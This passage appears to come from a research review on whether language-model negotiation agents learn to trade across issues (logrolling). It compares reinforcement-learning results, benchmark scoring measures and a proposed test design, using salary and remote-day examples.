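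Jiang and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding only its own points, with no instructions about strategy. In Deal or No Deal and in a job interview with five issues, it still learned to concede what it valued less in return for what it valued more. It also revealed its own values less often than before and made more use of what the counterpart said. This works well when the counterpart keeps sharing information, and here the counterpart was an untrained copy of the same small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. If both sides learned to reveal less, each would have less information for finding trades.

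The agent's average score in new Deal or No Deal scenarios rose from 0.52 to 0.70, and in the job interview from 0.25 to 0.35. When the researchers instead trained each reply without regard to later turns, the scores reached only 0.58 and 0.28. In haggling over a single price, the two kinds of training did about equally well (0.55 and 0.54). This suggests that learning to trade across issues requires crediting messages for their later benefits. But in a game about dividing camping supplies, the full method scored 0.45, slightly below training on separate replies and well below another method's 0.54.

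These scores reward speed as well as good deals. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a deal worth eight points after five turns scores slightly less than one worth six points after two (1.05 against 1.08), so the agent sometimes has reason to stop before it finds the best trade. Its payoffs rose in all six games even without the discount, so it didn't only learn to finish sooner. But in the camping game and another multi-issue game, it mainly got faster at reaching acceptable proposals.

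### When training mostly teaches claiming

A larger experiment gave less encouraging results for logrolling. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model as sellers, ranging from 2.3 billion effective parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 31 billion. Contracts had seven to ten terms, and neither side could see the other's priorities. The reward was the seller's payoff, from 0 for its worst contract to 1 for its best, with a penalty of 0.3 for failing to agree and small penalties for bad formatting or long negotiations. Every message in a conversation shared the credit for the result.

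The trained sellers then negotiated with two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. At its best, the 12-billion-parameter seller averaged 0.601, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6 Terra as sellers. The untrained version already scored 0.525, so a generally stronger model wasn't necessarily a better seller.

The researchers used two *learning rates*, which set how far each training step changes the model. The table compares the trained sellers with untrained ones of the same size, in scenarios where both reached a deal. Payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 100 for each party:

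| Size (billions) | Learning rate | Seller's gain on price and similar terms | Seller's gain on other terms | Change for buyer | Change in joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Lower | +1.0 | +1.5 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| 4.5 | Lower | +0.6 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| 12 | Lower | +4.9 | +1.6 | −5.7 | +0.8 |
| 31 | Lower | +6.2 | +1.6 | −7.2 | +0.5 |
| 2.3 | Tripled | +1.5 | +1.9 | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| 4.5 | Tripled | +3.7 | +5.1 | −5.5 | +3.3 |
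| 12 | Tripled | +6.2 | +1.5 | −4.2 | +3.5 |
| 31 | Tripled | +6.5 | +1.5 | −3.9 | +4.2 |

For the two larger models, 75% to 81% of the seller's gain came from price and similar terms, which Tabacof and Joglekar call distributive. Like Davidson and colleagues, they use the word for any term on which the two sides want opposite things, so many of these terms are integrative issues under the definitions used here. Gains on them can therefore come from logrolling as well as from pure claiming. For example, a seller that gives the buyer a preferred car interior in return for a higher price is logrolling, and its whole gain is counted under price.

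The buyers' losses are better evidence. Logrolling should benefit buyers too, but at the lower learning rate they lost about nine points for every ten that the two larger seller models gained, and the joint payoff didn't change detectably. At triple that rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained, so the larger models seem to have learned some logrolling as well as how to claim a larger share. The 4.5-billion-parameter model raised the joint payoff at both rates.

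The largest model at the lower rate did nearly the opposite of logrolling on the other terms, such as the car interior. It gained 1.6 points on them while the buyer lost 4.0, so the concessions it won were worth more to the buyer than to the model.

The researchers tried a ten times higher rate only on the smallest model. The seller gained 10.5 points and the buyer lost the same amount, so the joint payoff did not change. Most of the seller's gain came against GPT-5.6 Terra, which belongs to the same family as the buyers used in training. This seller's messages also got worse, and over 90% of them included fragments of code meant for the negotiation software.

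Training also changed how the larger sellers opened. Before training, the 31-billion-parameter model named specific terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations. After training at the tripled rate, it did so in nearly all of them, proposing about six terms. These openings may have worked as anchors, as logrolling offers did in Moran and Ritov's experiments. But they can't be essential to improvement, because the 4.5-billion-parameter model improved its score the most at that rate and opened with specific terms only 21% of the time.

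Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version once and chose these measures after seeing the results, so another training run might show a different balance between claiming and trading. The improvements were also less certain in used-car sales, which they left out of training. Only two of the eight sellers they tested there at the two main rates showed a clear gain.

### Why a selfish reward can favour claiming

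An agent rewarded for its own payoff can still benefit from logrolling. A perfect negotiator with that reward would always reach the Pareto frontier, because at any other package it could gain more without hurting the counterpart. But an agent that learns by trial and error will pick up whatever works most reliably, and claiming value has several advantages.

Asking for a higher price is easier to learn than finding the right trade. A seller always wants more money, so asking for it can help in every scenario. The right trade depends on the counterpart's priorities, which Tabacof and Joglekar drew again for each scenario, so the seller has to discover them each time.

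An agent can also gain more by claiming value than by trading. In the Deal or No Deal example, taking the hat gained the agent twice as much as swapping a ball for a book, although only the swap raised the joint payoff. The counterpart also has to accept each move, and the buyers in Tabacof and Joglekar's experiment had little reason to resist demands. They had no alternative offer, and their prompts described any deal above their walk-away value as better than none. An agent that trains against such buyers learns that demands usually succeed.

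Researchers could reward the joint payoff instead. In the salary example, with salary at level s and remote days at level r, an employer's reward would change from

140 − 25s − 10r to 140 − 15s + 15r.

With the selfish reward, every remote day loses points, so the best package is the lowest salary with no remote days. With the joint reward, each remote day adds 15 points, so the best package is the good trade, the lowest salary with all four remote days.

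However, an agent with this reward would be a poor representative on issues where the two sides have equal stakes. In New Recruit, every salary gives the manager and candidate a total of 4,800 points, so a manager's agent trained on the joint payoff would get the same reward whether the salary was $30,000 or $44,000. And if the candidate's payoff table used numbers three times as large, the employer's agent in the salary example would learn to give the candidate everything.

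A compromise is to count the counterpart's points at half their value. The employer's reward is then

140 − 20s + 2.5r,

and the best package is still the lowest salary with four remote days. The agent learns to concede when the counterpart gains more than twice what it loses, as with remote days, but it still holds out for a low salary in New Recruit, where each concession costs the manager as much as it gives the candidate.

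Even this reward could produce giveaways like those in the car negotiations. From the compromise at salary level 2 with two remote days, the employer's agent earns 5 extra points of reward by granting the other two days and getting nothing back. If the candidate then refuses to lower the salary, the employer has lost 20 points of real payoff. A selfish agent would have reason to withhold the days until the candidate offered something in return. To calculate either reward, the trainer also needs to know the counterpart's payoffs, which is easy in a simulation but not with real customers.

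Another option is to keep the selfish reward and train against a firmer counterpart. Suppose the candidate refuses anything worth less than the 70 points from the compromise. The employer can then no longer profit by demanding the lowest salary and leaving the remote days at two, because that package gives the candidate only 50 points. The employer's best acceptable package is the lowest salary with three remote days, worth 110 points to the employer and 75 to the candidate. The employer's agent would still try to get as much as it could, but it would have to learn to trade to do so.

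## What a test of logrolling has to measure

A study can report that a model negotiates well without showing that it ever traded one issue for another. For example, Sehgal and colleagues tested agents on New Recruit, a hiring negotiation in which payoffs add up across seven issues. The paper attributes the strategic difficulty to private information and the need to find logrolling trades, but its main measure is how often the agents reached a deal.

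The study tested whether language models adapt to the passing of time. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree, and each message took as long as it would to say aloud at ordinary speed. In one condition, the models learned the limit only at the start. In the other, they also saw the remaining seconds at every turn. These updates raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%, with 300 negotiations in each condition. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a clock, 98% to 100% ended in a deal.

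The results under message limits show that the model could reach agreement when it didn't have to keep track of time. Sehgal and colleagues take this as a sign of high strategic competence, but reaching agreement in this task takes little skill. Each side's walk-away value is 4,500 points, and choosing a middle option on every issue would give the manager 8,275 points and the candidate 10,500. The prompts also told both agents to look for trades, so they didn't have to discover for themselves that their interests weren't completely opposed.

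### What the offers were worth

For the negotiations with message limits, the paper reports only the share that ended in a deal. For those with a clock, it also reports the average joint payoff of the last offer, whether or not anyone accepted it. That average was 19,476 points without time updates and 19,454 with them, so the updates made deals eight times as common without improving the last offers. Agents who received updates were more willing to accept, with odds of acceptance more than six times as high for the same deadline and payoff.

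An average of about 19,500 is 82% of the maximum joint payoff, which sounds good. The payoff tables show how much of it a pair could get without logrolling:

| Issue | Joint payoff, middle option | Joint payoff, best option |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Location | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Start date | 2,600 | 4,000 |
| Vacation | 2,600 | 4,000 |
| First salary review | 2,100 | 2,500 |
| Start of insurance | 675 | 900 |
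| Development budget | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| Total | 18,775 | 23,800 |

(Insurance and the budget have two middle options each, and the table uses the better one.)

Meeting halfway on every issue earns a pair 79% of the maximum. A pair that also notices that both sides want the largest development budget gets 20,375 points, or 86%, without trading anything. That is about 900 points more than the agents' last offers were worth.

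You also can't tell from the total where the agents went wrong. If every final offer included the largest budget, the other six issues were worth about 14,700 points on average. That is less than the 15,575 from meeting halfway on them, so the agents would not have logrolled at all. If every final offer included a budget of $1,500, the other six issues were worth about 16,300 points, a fifth of the way from the halfway total to the total from the best trades, so the agents would have logrolled a little.

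Deal rates can even rank models in the opposite order from joint payoffs. These are results from the condition with time updates:

| Model | Deals closed | Joint payoff of last offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 18,644 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 32.3% | 19,454 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.7% | 20,760 |
| GPT-5 | 3.3% | 21,796 |

GPT-5 closed few deals partly because its long reasoning left time for only two or three messages. The payoff figures are also approximate, because agents could leave terms out of a proposal and incomplete offers may have lowered some averages. Even so, choosing a negotiator by deal rate would mean picking the model whose offers had the lowest combined value for the two sides.

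### How measures disagree about the same deal

The salary and remote-days example makes it easier to compare the usual measures. Here are five possible deals:

| Deal | Employer | Candidate | Difference | Joint payoff | Trade index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle option on both issues | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Lowest salary, four remote days | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1 |
| Salary level 1, four remote days | 75 | 110 | 35 | 185 | 0.75 |
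| Lowest salary, no remote days | 140 | 0 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Top salary, no remote days | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | −1 |

A deal rate counts all five deals the same. Measures of equality don't detect trades either. *Moving outside the board room*, an experiment on people who walked while they negotiated, measures fairness by subtracting one side's points from the other's. By that measure, the compromise is perfectly fair, although nobody has traded anything, and so is the bad trade, which gives each side 40 points. The deal at 75 and 110 scores much worse, although both sides prefer it to the compromise.

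The last column measures the trade itself:

index = (joint payoff − 140) / 60.

The index is 0 for the compromise, 1 for the best trade, and negative when the pair trade the wrong way. With salary at level s and remote days at level r, the joint payoff is 140 − 15s + 15r, so the index simplifies to (r − s)/4. It is positive only when the pair set remote days at a higher level than salary, which is what logrolling means here. A deal in which the employer wins both issues outright scores 0.

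For other additive payoff tables, researchers can replace 140 with the joint payoff from meeting halfway and 60 with the difference between that payoff and the maximum. *The Impact of Mixed Emotions on Creativity in Negotiation* describes a similar comparison in an experiment with people. In its scenario, the owners of an ice-cream shop and a bakery plan a shared store. The researchers compared joint payoffs with a threshold of 16,100 points, the level they associated with a zero-sum mindset.

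Chance is another useful baseline. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the agents lost 20.5% of the available joint payoff, while packages drawn at random from those both sides would accept lost 24.1% on average. The agents therefore kept almost 80% of the available points but closed only about 15% of the gap between chance and the maximum.

### The problem of scale

The index adds the two sides' points together, so it works only if both use the same scale. Tripling the candidate's points and recalculating the index would give the good trade a score of 0.86 and the employer's complete surrender a score of 1.

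Researchers can prevent this by rescaling both tables so that each side's best package is worth the same. Rescaling removes the effect of arbitrary units, but it assumes that the negotiation matters equally to both sides. If the contract includes a price, money is a more natural scale.

Distance to the Pareto frontier can avoid the comparison. For any deal, researchers can calculate how many more points one side could have had without leaving the other worse off. At the compromise, the employer could have had 110 points instead of 70, with the candidate at 75. The employer's missed gain is therefore 40, and tripling the candidate's points wouldn't change it. Researchers should calculate the missed gain separately for each side, because adding the two would bring back the problem of scale.

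The distance to the frontier can also mislead, because it doesn't distinguish a trade from one side giving in. If the candidate accepts the lowest salary and no remote days, the missed gain is zero for both sides, even though the candidate has given in on both issues. The index detects this, so a test should report both measures, together with each side's own payoff.

### Benchmarks that score acceptable deals

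*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), an influential early benchmark, uses the number of acceptable deals as its main score. It adapts a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate a large project, such as an airport. The parties negotiate five issues, with 720 possible packages. Each party has a secret payoff table and a minimum score it will accept. After 24 turns, the party proposing the project names a final package. The package succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the project's funder.

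GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games and satisfied all six parties in 33%, compared with 20% and 8% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's success rate fell to 60% when Abdelnabi and colleagues removed an instruction to infer what the other parties wanted, so thinking about priorities seems to have helped. But a package that barely meets five parties' minimums counts as a success just as much as the best one available. The researchers also recorded the average score of all six parties for each proposal, which is closer to a measure of joint gain.

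Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with other models in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* and found that the ranking of models depended on the game. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of the original games and GPT-4o mini in 55%, but in another of the benchmark's games Mistral-Small never succeeded, while GPT-4o mini's success rate stayed at 55%. GPT-4o mini's success rate also ranged from 5% to 65% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt included.

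The benchmark also recorded how often agents leaked their secret scores, but the reproduction found that most leaks in its runs came from formatting errors. If a model omitted the tags around its public answer, the software showed its private notes to the other parties. The games were also less varied than they seemed. All five involved construction projects, as did ten more that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated with the original prompt.

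They also wrote a simple program to play the games. Each party changes the last proposal in its own favor, one issue at a time in random order, until the proposal meets that party's minimum. No party infers what the others want, yet the program satisfied all six parties in 47% of the original games, more than GPT-4 did. A test can evidently be hard for language models without requiring them to understand each other's priorities.

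Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added three measures of the outcome: the sum of the parties' scores, the lowest score and the product of the scores. Unlike the sum, the product always ranks deals in the same order if one party's points are tripled. In the salary example, the product is 4,900 for the compromise, 8,250 for the deal at 75 and 110, and 10,000 for the best trade. But the product falls to zero when one side gets nothing, so it mixes the size of the joint gain with how the parties divide it.

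Reaching agreement may not leave the parties better off. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested a five-party game in which four votes were enough for a deal and one party secretly wanted the talks to fail. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but the rate of agreements in which a party accepted less than its walk-away value was 67.8%. With reasoning turned on, these figures were 95.5% and 14.7%. A ranking by agreement alone would place the version without reasoning first, even though it made far more of these mistakes.

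### A counterpart with known rules

When two language models bargain with each other, a poor deal could be the fault of either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *TERMS-Bench* by making the counterpart a program. The program has a secret limit price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance, and it follows fixed rules that set the chance of each response. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them. Every model tested faces the same 1,800 situations, and the researchers can calculate a near-optimal strategy for comparison.

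Twelve of the 13 models closed more than 93% of the negotiations in which a worthwhile deal was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most, 99.9%, but took only 52% of the available gain. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and took 69%. When no worthwhile deal existed, the models almost never agreed to a deal, so their high deal rates didn't come from accepting everything.

Zhang and colleagues also varied what the model knew. In one condition, it had to infer the counterpart's secrets. In another, it received the correct probabilities, given the evidence so far. In a third, it learned the secrets themselves. This divides the gap between the model and the reference strategy into three parts:

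best − unaided = (with probabilities − unaided) + (with secrets − with probabilities) + (best − with secrets).

The last part is the loss that remains when the model has all the information. It made up 98% of the gap for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, which evidently couldn't use what it knew. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 did at least as well as the reference strategy once it learned the secrets, though the correct probabilities barely helped it. So the view that models fail to act on their knowledge may be true of only some models.

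TERMS-Bench can't test logrolling, because its negotiations concern only a price. Zhang and colleagues leave richer negotiations with several issues to future work. The salary example shows how the method could carry over. Suppose a scripted employer accepts any package worth at least 70 points to it. A candidate's agent might get the following:

| What the agent knows about the employer | Deal | Candidate | Trade index |
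|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Middle option on both issues | 70 | 0 |
| Priority ranking | Salary level 1, three remote days | 85 | 0.5 |
| Full payoff table | Lowest salary, four remote days | 100 | 1 |

The most the candidate could get from this employer is 110 points, at salary level 1 with four remote days. By TERMS-Bench's method, the agent with the full table would still have 10 points to gain, but taking them would lower the index to 0.75. A test of logrolling should therefore apply the subtraction to the index as well as to the agent's own payoff. Otherwise, an agent that claims more for itself will score as a better trader.

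### Cases that models may have memorised

New Recruit has been a standard teaching exercise for years, and material about it is easy to find online. MIT's *New Recruit Negotiations* is a set of lecture slides reviewing the exercise. The slides for another class, MIT's *Negotiator's Dilemma*, list both sides' points for two compatible issues in a recruiter's negotiation with a candidate. A model trained on such pages might propose a good package because it has memorized the answer.

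When a negotiation case has fixed payoff tables, the packages with the highest joint payoff never change. In the version used by Sehgal and colleagues, these packages combine an August 1 start, ten days of vacation, a $2,500 development budget, a salary review after one month and insurance from the first day. Salary and location can be anything. Zhu and colleagues argue that live negotiation has no fixed answer key because the result depends on both parties, but in such a case this is true only of how the parties divide the gain.

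Remembering the case could also lower a model's score. In the MIT slides, both sides want the job to be in San Francisco. In the version used by Sehgal and colleagues, the manager prefers Los Angeles, the candidate prefers El Paso, and the stakes are equal. A model that remembered location as a shared interest would get that issue wrong. A test that uses the published version can't rule out memorisation, though none of this shows that any model has memorised the case.

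### A test that could separate the four explanations

The design below is an inference from the strengths and faults of these studies, and none of them used it as a whole. It starts from what each explanation predicts:

| If models miss trades because… | they should trade better when… |
|---|---|
| revealing priorities is risky | the counterpart can't use the information against them |
| they assume that interests are opposed | they learn that priorities differ |
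| good packages are hard to find | there are fewer issues to settle |
| they fail to act on what they know | they only have to choose a package, without bargaining for it |

Before any bargaining, researchers should check that the model understands its own payoffs. Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, asked models how many points each item was worth to them and how many they could earn at most. A model that gets these wrong may miss trades simply because it misreads its payoff table.

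**Tables with and without a trade.** Each agent should play the same role twice, keeping its own table but facing a counterpart with a different one. In the salary example, the second employer could have the same priorities as the candidate, so there is nothing to gain from trading. The candidate's agent may reasonably open with the same offer in both games, but its later offers should differ as it learns what the employer wants. If they don't, a good result in the first game may be luck or habit. The comparison also helps show whether the agent assumes that interests are opposed, which is correct in the second game and wrong in the first.

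If both sides in the first game can get 90 points by walking away, the only acceptable package is the lowest salary with four remote days. Agents that refuse anything worse than their alternative must then trade to reach a deal. If both sides can get 105 points by walking away, no package is good enough and both should walk away. Testing both versions distinguishes an agent that trades from one that agrees to anything.

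Some agents should see the counterpart's priority ranking, and others its full payoff table. A separate copy of the model should see both sides' payoff tables and name the package with the highest joint payoff. If the copy succeeds but the informed agents miss the trade, the model can find good packages but doesn't use that ability when it bargains, as the fourth explanation predicts. If the copy fails too, the model has trouble with the search or the arithmetic. Repeating the comparison with two, five and ten issues, while keeping the share of the joint payoff that depends on trading the same, would show whether search becomes a greater obstacle as the number of issues grows.

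A scripted employer with fixed rules can test whether an agent playing a job candidate misses trades because it fears that revealing its priorities will be used against it. In one version, the employer decides which packages to accept before the conversation and ignores anything the candidate says about priorities. In the other, it demands more once it learns that remote days matter most to the candidate. The researchers should tell the agent which employer it faces. If the agent trades better with the first, fear of exploitation is part of the reason it misses trades with the second.

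The script mustn't do the logrolling itself. Suppose it starts from the lowest salary with no remote days and concedes the days first. An agent that refuses four times and then accepts will get the best trade, with an index of 1, without any skill. If the script instead alternates between conceding a step of salary and a remote day, a passive agent never scores above 0. The script's wording also needs separate control. In TERMS-Bench, all 13 models earned less when the counterpart's messages gave informative hints about its stance, although the hints didn't change the counterpart's decisions.

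A test of logrolling needs to score compatible issues, on which both sides want the same outcome, separately from trades. Agreement on a compatible issue can raise the joint payoff without any trade, as it does for the development budget in New Recruit. If an agent misses a compatible issue, that suggests it assumed the two sides' interests were opposed, unless it was bluffing.

The label "integrative" can obscure this difference. Some researchers apply it to single issues, and others, such as Davidson and colleagues, apply it to whole games. Zhu and colleagues also count games in which the parties can raise their combined total just by adopting terms that suit both. So a high score on an "integrative" task may not be evidence of logrolling.

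**New labels and reversed roles.** New payoff tables that rename and reorder the issues would prevent a model from reciting a known case. Some versions should also reverse the priorities usually expected of each role. If the employer cares most about limiting remote days and the candidate cares most about salary, the best trade is the top salary with no remote days. An agent that expects every employer to put salary first will misjudge this case. Without this control, researchers could mistake memory or stereotypes for skill, though the control doesn't favour any of the four explanations.

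Asking the agent to fill in a blank table of its counterpart's payoffs can show whether it starts with the fixed-pie assumption and whether it learns. If the agent fills in the table correctly but then makes poor offers, that is evidence that it doesn't use what it knows. Researchers should ask in a copy of the conversation, since a question about the counterpart's priorities might prompt the agent to think about them.

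The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a test shouldn't rely on a model's confidence to show whether it has correctly identified the counterpart's top priority. Confidence averaged 0.537 when the model was right and 0.520 when it was wrong. A test also has to measure the quality of deals separately from the accuracy of beliefs. Pairs with more accurate beliefs lost 20.0% of the available joint payoff, only slightly less than the 21.3% that the other pairs lost.

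Researchers should record every turn, calculate what each offer was worth to both sides, and note who revealed a priority, who first proposed an efficient package and, if it failed, why. If nobody proposed one, the agents may not have found one. If one agent proposed one and the second refused, the second may have been bargaining hard or may not have seen its value. Erdogan and colleagues capture part of this by comparing the best proposal with the final deal. The record can also show whether an agent gave up remote days in return for a lower salary or conceded them for nothing.

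All these versions need many more negotiations than most studies run. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used 20 games per setting. When they kept the scores of one game and changed only its description, Mistral-Small's success rate fell from 80% to 60%, a difference of four games that could easily be due to chance.
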